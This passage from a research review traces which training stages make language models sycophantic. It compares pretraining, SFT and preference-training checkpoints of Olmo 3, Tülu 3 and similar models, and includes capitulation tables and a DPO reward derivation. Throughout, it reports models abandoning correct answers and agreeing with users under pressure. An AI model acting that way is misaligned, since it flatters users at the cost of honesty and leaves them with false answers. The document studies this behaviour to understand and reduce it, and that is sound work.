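Tülu 3 8B's checkpoint after preference training (DPO) removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the released model yields on, and a sibling model removed 19%. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since only one further stage separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model, and two nearly identical models should yield on the same questions. The base model predicted almost nothing, so pretraining largely did not determine which questions Tülu 3 8B yields on.

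Even within pretraining, the questions on which a model yielded kept changing. In most models, neighbouring checkpoints yielded on few of the same questions, apart from those on which they also changed their answers without pressure. K2-Horizon's pattern was stable during midtraining, but it still predicted little about the released model.

Olmo 3 7B Think had acquired nearly all of its pattern by the end of SFT, so DPO may not have the special role that the table might suggest. The Olmo developers also trained five versions of the base model by reinforcement learning alone. For these versions, the base predicted between 33% and 94% of the remaining error across all the kinds of pressure. A base model's weak points can therefore survive some kinds of post-training. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning preserved them or those versions simply changed less from the base.

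Chance may explain some of the difference between sibling models. Huang and Cai trained one model per recipe, and two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds might also yield on different questions.

Huang and Cai tried to predict the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. Their predictions had 90% precision when based on the model's own DPO checkpoint and 50% when based on another assistant trained from the same base model, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer who has tested one assistant therefore knows only roughly where another from the same base will fail.

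### Signs early in pretraining

Some prerequisites for yielding appear very early in pretraining. *Learning to be fooled* (2026), an anonymous study described by Huang and Cai, adds a suggested answer to questions and tracks its effect through the pretraining of Olmo 2. The suggestion began to sway the model within a few billion tokens. Leading questions also had effects on particular items that persisted through training, even after the researchers adjusted for the model's answers to neutral wordings.

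*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found a similar onset in a model's statements about itself. At initialisation, an OLMo model's rate of denial differed by 0.4 percentage points across five framings of the prompt. From the first billion tokens onwards, the spread stayed above 31 points, and it was 43 at the end of pretraining. This suggests that fitting an answer to the tone of the prompt is among the first things a text predictor learns, although the study did not test factual questions with a user pushing for an error.

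Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked inside the model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, here including sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. At each of 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, they prompted the model to write about a character with the trait and a character without it. A judge model discarded the incoherent or unsuitable texts. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two remaining sets:

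**v** = **h̄**(with trait) − **h̄**(without trait)

Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations while the model writes should then strengthen the trait. This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although they pointed in a different direction from the later ones (the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). The steering effect for sycophancy weakened after DPO but did not disappear.

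Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the trait and post-training adjusts its strength, and they therefore recommend intervening in pretraining. The claim that pretraining forms the trait is well supported if "trait" means an internal representation. But a model can represent flattery, as it must to predict a novel with a flatterer in it, without flattering its own users. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract and use a sycophancy vector at Apertus's earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, yet Huang and Cai found that Apertus yielded little until SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also did not test their recommendation directly, because they changed activations in trained models rather than the training data.

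A base model's internal activations hold some information about later yielding. When Huang and Cai added these activations to their predictions, the gain rose by 0.17 to 0.18 for the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistants and by 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter versions. Activations from unrelated models raised it less, but the margins of error for the base-model results reach the range of those smaller increases or end at its edge.

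### Chatbot text in web data

Preference training may also affect a base model indirectly. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and developers collect web pages for pretraining. If preference training made one of those chatbots too ready to apologise and agree, a new base model would learn to predict such replies and would tend to produce similar ones when a prompt labels one speaker as an assistant.

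A researcher comparing training stages would then find yielding in the base model and wrongly attribute it to pretraining, although the habit began with another model's preference training. Preference training might also appear to add little, because agreement would have less room to rise. With the reward and strength from the worked example (β = 1), an assistant that starts at 30% agreement gains 24 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% gains only 6.

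This could help explain why recent base models yield in conversation. The jump in Olmo 3 7B is at least compatible with it, since midtraining instructions resemble chatbot text more than ordinary web pages do, but Apertus again fits less well. Chatbot text can't be the only source of agreement in base models, because ChatGPT came out only weeks before Perez and colleagues published their results, too late to have shaped the models they tested. Conversations between like-minded people remain a plausible explanation for the agreement in those models.

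Comparing older and newer base models does not test the idea cleanly, because newer models also differ in size, data filtering and how much instruction text developers deliberately add. A better experiment would train two models on the same recent web data, but remove chatbot conversations from one model's copy.

### Changing the data on purpose

The three histories show only correlations between changes in training data and changes in behaviour. Huang and Cai acknowledge that the text, training objective, length of training and model size change together, so they can locate a change but not isolate its cause. The early appearance of persona vectors and sensitivity to framing is even weaker evidence about the role of data, because it is not tied to any particular change in the training data.

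*Learning to be fooled* adds training interventions, but Huang and Cai's summary covers only the study's observations during normal training. Three other experiments show that deliberate changes before or after pretraining can be informative, though none measures yielding to a user.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases such as framing effects and the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They combined base models with different fine-tuning data and repeated the runs with different random seeds. The biases came mainly from pretraining, while instruction tuning and the random seed had only minor effects. This can be reconciled with Huang and Cai's apparently opposite result for individual questions, because the behaviours differ and a model can inherit a general susceptibility from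 pretraining while later training determines where it shows.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes edits to the training mix of Olmo 3 7B that changed how the model opened its answers to mathematics problems. With the standard mix, the most likely first word was "Answer". After one of the edits it was "To", and the model began a worked solution more often. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.3%, although the change in openings may not be the reason. Small edits like these could plausibly also change how a model begins its reply to an objection, and whether it begins by apologising or by defending its answer shapes the rest of the reply.

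The third experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changed documents about how AI systems behave and found effects that partly survived post-training.

For Olmo 3 7B, the equivalent test would restart from the end of the first pretraining stage, where capitulation was 0.24, and repeat midtraining with the instructions replaced by other text of the same length. If capitulation still rose to 0.59, the instructions would not be the cause.

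## Whether instruction tuning or preference training adds more

Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, but few have tested a model just before that stage. Several groups did so in 2026, using open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. Their conclusions conflict, in one case about the same model. The terminology is also confusing, because some researchers use "instruction tuning" for SFT alone and others use it for all of post-training, including preference training.

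### Three models at every released stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, an assistant the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The developers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO for preference training, then RLVR. For SmolLM3, the company Hugging Face used APO, a close relative of DPO, and then merged the result with a version of the model trained for long texts.

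The researchers ran three public benchmarks on each checkpoint:

- SycEval measures how often a challenge turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. The questions were 500 grade-school maths problems and 500 medical questions.
- The opinion questions from Perez and colleagues' 2022 study are scored by how often a model sides with the user, so a model with no leaning would score 50%.
- ELEPHANT measures how a model treats people who ask for personal advice: whether it validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts their framing of the problem.

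Only SycEval tests whether a model keeps a true belief. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
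| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's and at least 85% of the final model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those increases were in Olmo 3, and the other was in Tülu 3's opinion score. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because most of it is already present by the end of SFT.

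The 92% figure includes whatever the base model already did, so it does not measure what SFT added. Raw scores also make the stages look more alike than they are on the opinion questions, where 50% is neutral. Tülu 3's score rose from 72.1% for the base model to 92.0% after preference training. Preference training accounted for 7.2 of those 19.9 points, or more than a third.

Olmo 3's opinion score rose most during the later RLVR stage, by 11.7 points. The developers released only the prompts and rewards for that stage, so Yang and colleagues had no training responses to examine.

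On SycEval, SFT seems to make all three models less sycophantic. The breakdown by subject gives a different picture.

| Answers abandoned (%) | Maths: base | SFT | Preference training | Medicine: base | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 76.8 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 69.9 |

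SFT made the models much better at defending correct maths answers and worse at defending correct medical ones. A model can check a sum by redoing it but can't check a medical fact that way. Preference training then made all three models defend correct medical answers less often, and Olmo 3's overall rise of 3.3 points came entirely from maths.

The overall scores can also move because the mix of questions changes. SycEval counts only challenges to answers the model first got right, so as a model improves at maths, maths questions make up more of its score. The published rates imply that maths made up about a third of the challenges to Tülu 3's base model but more than half of those to its SFT checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint scored 50.9% and the base model 59.0%, but with the base model's mix of questions, the SFT checkpoint would have scored about 62%.

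### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring how strongly each training dataset activates an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This direction is similar to the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining.

They began by showing the finished model 450 of the opinion questions twice each, once followed by the answer letter that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. As before, the direction is an average difference in activations, here between the two letters.

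To check that the direction affects behaviour, they steered the model with it on 20 new prompts. A judge model rated the sycophancy of the answers out of 100. The rating rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3. (Steering Olmo 3 at a different layer raised it by 7 points.)

They then ran samples of the training data through the model. For each example *x*, they averaged the activations over the assistant's response, subtracted the average **μ** for all the sampled data, and measured how far the remainder pointed along the direction:

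*s*(*x*) = (**ā**(*x*) − **μ**) · **v̂**

Here **v̂** is the direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means a response activates the direction more than the average training example does.

SFT data and the preferred responses in preference data had similar average scores. The two averages were equal for SmolLM3 (0.025), while the preferred responses scored higher for Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower for Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models encounter most sycophantic text during SFT.

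They describe these scores as suggestive, not as proof of a cause. Nobody retrained a model without the high-scoring datasets to see whether it became less sycophantic. The top dataset for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 is also puzzling, because it consists of school maths problems about named people. In one, a Mr. Johnson takes his three children to the pool, and the user states no mistaken belief that the assistant could endorse. The high-scoring text tends to contain names and cheerful words, so the direction may partly measure friendliness.

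Average scores are an especially poor guide to preference training, because that stage trains a model on the difference between two responses. If both responses in a pair score equally high, the pair does not push the model along the direction. In all three families, the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one by 0.020 to 0.025 on average, so preference training favoured the direction. Counting examples cannot show how much that mattered.

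### Separating firmness from pressure

A model that changes its answers less often after post-training may have become harder to influence, or it may just have been surer of its answers to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate these explanations by placing a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and comparing the probabilities the model gives each answer letter with and without the added sentence.

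Let *â* be the model's own answer to the plain question and *x* the answer that the added sentence names. Write *p*₀ for the probabilities without the sentence and *p* for those with it. Then

gap₀ = log *p*₀(*â*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

gap = log *p*(*â*) − log *p*(*x*)

push = gap₀ − gap

The starting gap, gap₀, is the model's firmness on that question, and the push is how much of this lead the sentence removes. A flip happens when *x* becomes the model's top answer, which requires

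push ≥ gap₀

Suppose two models answer a question with two options, and the user's suggestion lowers each model's log-odds of the correct answer by 2. This divides the odds of the correct answer by *e*², or about 7.4.

| | Less firm model | Firmer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer before | 75% | 98% |
| Starting gap | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Push | 2 | 2 |
| Gap afterwards | −0.9 | 1.9 |
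| Probability of correct answer afterwards | 29% | 87% |
| Flips? | Yes | No |

The suggestion carried the same weight with both models, but a researcher who counted only flips would call the second one more resistant.

Post-training makes models hold their answers much more firmly. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Post-training increased the median lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up 2- to 20-fold, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. A suggestion shifted a given model by roughly similar amounts whether it held an answer firmly or loosely, so how often it changed its answer depended mostly on the size of its leads. A firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

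De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied the same kind of split to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They too found that instruction tuning works mainly by increasing firmness. Overall, small instruction-tuned models were often easier to sway than their base versions, while large ones were usually harder to sway. These results cannot show whether SFT or preference training made the models firmer, because in most of the comparisons "instruction-tuned" means the finished assistant. Only OLMo 2 came with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints at matched sizes, and the paper did not analyse those as a separate mechanism.

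### Deference in base models, capitulation in assistants

Yao and colleagues tested whether post-training creates deference by measuring how far claims in the prompt pushed a model. The base models all deferred to these claims, and they ranked sources in much the same way as the assistants built on them. For instance, a professor's claim generally pushed a model further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendant on four datasets. The same source pushed both models further in 196 of 200 cases.

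Some of this shift has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's claim did. Base models gave a little weight to a claim's source: a claim from the professor or the user moved the log-odds about one unit further than such a mention did. After post-training, this difference grew to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but hardly changed in the Llama 3.1 family, which includes Tülu 3.

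The pattern was different when the user challenged a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer, and compared models at similar levels of firmness. The Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in any fifth, except Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths. The released assistants gave up more than half of their correct answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% in the firmest.

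In Tülu 3, capitulation to user objections was highest just after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at each stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues could not measure how much the OLMo 2 base model capitulated, because it stopped answering with a letter once the user objected.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the assistants switched answers on 61 to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12 to 52% of their answers. In conversation, holding an answer firmly did little to stop most of them from switching. OLMo 2 abandoned all its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, dropping about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its least firm ones, so at least one post-training recipe let the model's confidence have some influence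 on whether it switched.

The claim that capitulation begins in post-training rests on three base models, and other evidence complicates it. In a study by Genadi and colleagues (2026), small base models dropped about half their answers when challenged. Huang and Cai saw some capitulation to bare challenges appear in Olmo 3 during midtraining, before any SFT. The base models in Yao and colleagues' experiment also gave in more often on one dataset with only two options per question, possibly because an objection to one answer implies the other.

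Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute models' susceptibility to misleading cues largely to post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, they tested five base models and their assistant versions with seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. Four of the base models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4% as often as their assistant versions did. The Llama 3.1 base model, for example, changed its answer 11 times in total, compared with about 5,950 times for the assistant.

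Those figures are counts of flips, so they also depend on how many questions each model answered correctly without the cue. They do not measure whether a suggestion affected a base model without changing its answer. But Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of the cues in base-model activations and found that the user's suggested answer left the clearest one, which fits the finding that base models already respond to such claims. Different prompts may explain why those responses rarely led to flips in one study but did so more often in the other, though nobody has tested this directly.

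The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, flipped about one and a half times as often as its assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter some of its pretraining data and write other parts of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the result, but they can't test this with their comparison.

### Two results for Olmo 3 7B

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised Olmo 3 7B's SycEval score by 3.3 points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the same stage raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from about 12% to 32%. Both groups tested the developers' own SFT and DPO checkpoints, so the difference must come from how they measured yielding.

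| | Yang and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 maths and medical questions with open answers | 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and academic subjects |
| Filter for known answers | Whatever the tested checkpoint first answered correctly | Only questions that all 49 checkpoints in the study answered correctly |
| Challenge | Always names a wrong answer | Disputes the answer without naming another |
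| Scoring | A judge model compares each answer with a reference | A fixed rule reads the answer letter |
| Base models | Included, with invented follow-up questions removed from their replies | Not tested |
| SFT to preference training | 60.5% to 63.8% | 12.5% to 31.6% |

The wording of the challenge is the best-supported explanation, because Blank and colleagues also varied it while keeping the models, questions and scoring the same. Their main result averages over 11 objections such as "That's wrong! Try again." With six other objections that named a particular wrong answer letter, the SFT checkpoint already abandoned 97.5% of its correct answers, and the preference-trained checkpoint abandoned 96.7%.

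| Answers abandoned (%) | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, no alternative named | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, wrong answer named | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, wrong answer named | 71.4 | 61.2 |

After preference training, Olmo 3 gave way to a weakly worded objection more often, by 19 percentage points, but to a strongly worded one slightly less often. It already gave way to the strong objection 97.5% of the time, which left almost no room for the test to detect an increase. Preference training seems to have taught the model to give way to weak objections too.

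SycEval's challenges are closer to the strong kind. For each correct answer, GPT-5.5 generated a wrong alternative and support for it. One challenge only asserts the alternative, and others add a claim of expertise, an argument or a made-up journal article. The tested model receives each challenge twice, once as a reply to its own answer and once in a new conversation, before the question. The score therefore combines capitulation with deference. It also counts cases where a model followed what looked like real evidence, which is not always sycophancy.

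After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 abandoned 86.7% of its correct medical answers under pressure, which left little room for that rate to rise during preference training. Limited room explains less of the maths result, because the model had abandoned only 46.9% of its correct maths answers and that rate still rose by just 6.6 points. The type of question probably matters as well.

The filter kept only the 7% of multiple-choice questions that all 49 checkpoints answered correctly, and these were mostly simple. Models probably hold such answers firmly, which would help explain why the SFT checkpoint rarely dropped them under a bare objection. Using the same questions throughout makes the training stages easier to compare. In SycEval, by contrast, a checkpoint that learns a few hard answers is then challenged on them too, and it may hold them loosely.

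Greater firmness is unlikely to explain why Olmo 3 capitulated more after preference training. Yao and colleagues found that firmness grew at every training stage in the closely related OLMo 2, which should have made its answers harder to change. Neither study of Olmo 3 includes a neutral follow-up like Huang and Cai's, so some of the changes counted in both may be unrelated to pressure.

Differences in scoring methods could shift the overall rates. A judge model has to assess whether a long, hedged reply still contains the right answer, whereas Blank and colleagues made the model answer with a letter. But each group scored both checkpoints the same way, so scoring would distort the comparison between stages only if preference training had changed how the model phrases its replies, for example by making it hedge more.

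The prompt given to base models affects how much SFT appears to add, but it cannot affect the comparison between SFT and preference training. In SycEval, base models replied to an objection after the words "Revised Answer:", which suggest that the answer should change, while the assistants received an ordinary chat message. This difference could help explain why base models abandoned many answers in SycEval but few under a bare objection in Yao's experiment.

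Many of the base models' replies on ELEPHANT were incoherent, and removing them changed the results substantially. Olmo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26% of all its replies to open-ended advice questions, but in 47% of the coherent ones. The SFT checkpoint did so in 84% of replies in both cases, so the rise from SFT was 58 points when all replies were counted and 37 points when only coherent ones were. Yang and colleagues used the coherent replies for their main comparison.

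The measurements agree better on Tülu 3. During preference training, its SycEval score fell from 50.9% to 45.1%, and Blank and colleagues found that its rate of capitulation to bare objections fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. The Allen Institute used DPO for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why this rate fell in Tülu 3 but more than doubled in Olmo 3. The two also differed in base model, fine-tuning data and preference pairs.

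Which stage adds more depends on the training recipe and the kind of pressure. After SFT, Olmo 3 gave way to bare objections 12.5% of the time, and preference training more than doubled that rate. Tülu 3 already had a habit of giving way after SFT, and preference training slightly weakened it. When users named a wrong answer, both models already gave way often by the end of SFT.

### Who wrote the fine-tuning data

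Yang and colleagues concede a serious objection to blaming SFT: other companies' assistants wrote much of the SFT data, and those assistants had already been through preference training. A new model could learn a habit of agreeing from their responses during SFT, much as a base model could learn it from chatbot conversations on the web.

The same objection applies to the finding that capitulation appears at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in Tülu 3, because that model also learned mostly from other models' responses. Testing more Tülu 3 checkpoints cannot resolve the objection, since the relevant preference training happened in another company's model.

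In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies along their sycophancy direction. The replies Reddit users preferred scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the alternatives, compared with a gap of 0.020 to 0.025 in the pairs used to train the three models. All the Reddit replies scored far below the SFT data. That could mean human preferences contribute little, but people on Reddit also write very differently from chat assistants. Reddit votes also don't show how the teacher models' developers collected or used their own preference data.

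A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with responses that a teacher model wrote before its preference training and the other with responses it wrote afterwards. If only the second copy gave in to pressure, the habit would have come from the teacher's preference training and spread through SFT. Even then, developers would have to start with the SFT data to keep the habit out of a new model.

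## Experiments that change the preference data

The most direct way to test the effect of preference data is to retrain a model on different preference pairs. The earliest work only examined existing pairs for signs that people favor agreement when they judge responses.

### What people reward when they compare responses

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a person preferred a response, all else equal.

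Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response preferred 56% of the time has a reward advantage of about 0.24, which would raise agreement from 30% to 35% in the earlier worked example (β = 1).

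Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction was little more than "that doesn't seem right to me", so the sycophantic answer may have scored higher because it was more detailed. The reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

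Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Some crowdworkers may therefore have chosen a sycophantic answer because they believed it, rather than because they liked agreement.

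Later audits found similarly small biases. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of a user's self-image. On advice questions from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred responses validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred responses also avoided direct guidance slightly more often (58% against 54%). They found no significant difference in how often responses accepted the user's framing of the problem, the behaviour closest to accepting a false premise.

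Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that needed correction. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, minus how often it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

| Dataset | Gap in agreement (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
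|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Most of the extra agreement was therefore appropriate. But a reward model might still learn from valid claims to score agreement highly, and then do the same when the claim is false. An audit of the labels can't show whether that happens.

### Replacing the models that write the pairs

Blank and colleagues tested the effect of preference data by retraining Olmo 3 7B. Its developers had used about 260,000 preference pairs, nearly half of them made by a method called delta learning. In that half, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, wrote every preferred response, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion, wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the responses, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better. The model in training is meant to learn from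 the difference in quality, even if neither response is excellent.

For a similar number of pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The other 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

Blank and colleagues started each run from the same SFT checkpoint, which gave up 12.5% of its correct answers under bare objections. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised this to 21.1%, and training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it to 38.1%. The official model, trained on the full dataset, gave up 31.6%.

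The researchers then kept the delta-learning prompts and had other models write the responses. They trained 15 new students, using nine teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and always pairing teachers from the same family. To predict how often a student would capitulate, they used the log-ratio of its teachers' own capitulation rates:

predictor = ln(*s*_C / *s*_R)

Here *s*_C is the rate for the teacher that wrote the chosen responses, and *s*_R is the rate for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. The table shows eight of the pairings.

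| Preferred teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
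| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The top and bottom rows come from the same two teachers with the labels reversed, which reduced capitulation from 38.1% to 0.6%. (The paper's main text gives the higher figure as 35%, but its full results give 38.1%.) The prompts and starting checkpoint were the same, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

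Reversing the labels did not make the student good at holding true beliefs. It still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, compared with 98.7% for the student trained on the original labels. The reversed-label student also scored 39.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, down from 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint. Part of that drop came from long replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

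It is less certain that the teachers' capitulation rates explain the students' rates. Within each family, the teachers also differ in size, and larger Qwen and Llama models mostly capitulate more. In a calculation from the published figures, the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts predicts the students' rates about as well as the teachers' capitulation rates do (R² of about 0.8).

Two pairs of teachers give conflicting evidence about these explanations. In OLMo 2, the smaller model capitulates more, and the student capitulated more when the smaller model's responses were preferred, which favours the explanation based on capitulation. Qwen3-14B capitulates slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring Qwen3-14B's responses nearly doubled the student's capitulation rate, to 24.5%. When the labels were reversed so that Qwen3-4B's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 6.6%. Students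 may be learning a broader style of larger assistants that includes giving way to objections.

### Why the student learns the difference between its teachers

Although DPO uses no reward model, it implies a reward. Solving the earlier reweighting formula for *r* gives the reward that would have produced a given change in probability:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = (1/β) · ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_base(*y* | *x*)) + constant

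The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict which response in each pair is labeled "preferred".

Suppose teacher C writes every preferred response and teacher R writes every rejected one. Given two unlabelled responses, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the best guess depends on how likely each teacher was to write each response:

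odds that *y*₁ is preferred = p_C(*y*₁) · p_R(*y*₂) / (p_C(*y*₂) · p_R(*y*₁))

Taking logarithms turns this into a difference between two scores, which is the form that the Bradley–Terry model requires. The score of each response, and so the reward that best explains the labels, is

*r*(*y*) = ln(p_C(*y*) / p_R(*y*))

A response gets zero reward if both teachers are equally likely to write it. It gets a positive reward if the preferred teacher is twice as likely to write it as the rejected teacher, even if both rarely write it. The student therefore learns how the preferred teacher differs from the rejected one, and it can go further in that direction than the preferred teacher does. With Qwen3-32B as the preferred teacher, the student capitulated 38.1% of the time, although Qwen3-32B's own rate was 13.6%. With OLMo 2 7B, which capitulated 46.4% of the time, the student's rate was 17.9%,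 because the rejected teacher also capitulated often.

The derivation applies to the prompts used in training, where users hardly ever dispute a fact. Replacing p_C/p_R with the ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates therefore assumes that a difference learned on ordinary requests carries over to prompts where the user objects. The mathematics does not guarantee this, but it is plausible because habits can spread between prompts, as they did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

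### The same test on Tülu 3, and other training methods

Blank and colleagues found that the preference pairs could explain why preference training had opposite effects on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT judge choose between responses from many models and did not use delta learning. Blank and colleagues started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and kept Tülu 3's preference prompts, but used Qwen3-32B for the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones.

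| Tülu 3 8B | Bare objection | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Official preference pairs | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu prompts, Qwen3 responses | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 28.6% | 60.8% |

Both replacement datasets more than doubled capitulation to bare objections, so the effect does not depend on Olmo 3's base model or fine-tuning data. None of the three datasets made Tülu 3 more likely to accept a wrong answer the user named. The student may learn from the Qwen3 pairs to give in only when the objection does not suggest another answer.

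Six other contrastive methods, which also raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, had an effect similar to DPO's. They left Olmo 3's capitulation rate between 32.4% and 44.5%, compared with 31.6% for the official DPO model. The most extreme result is less reliable because almost half of that model's replies to objections contained no readable answer.

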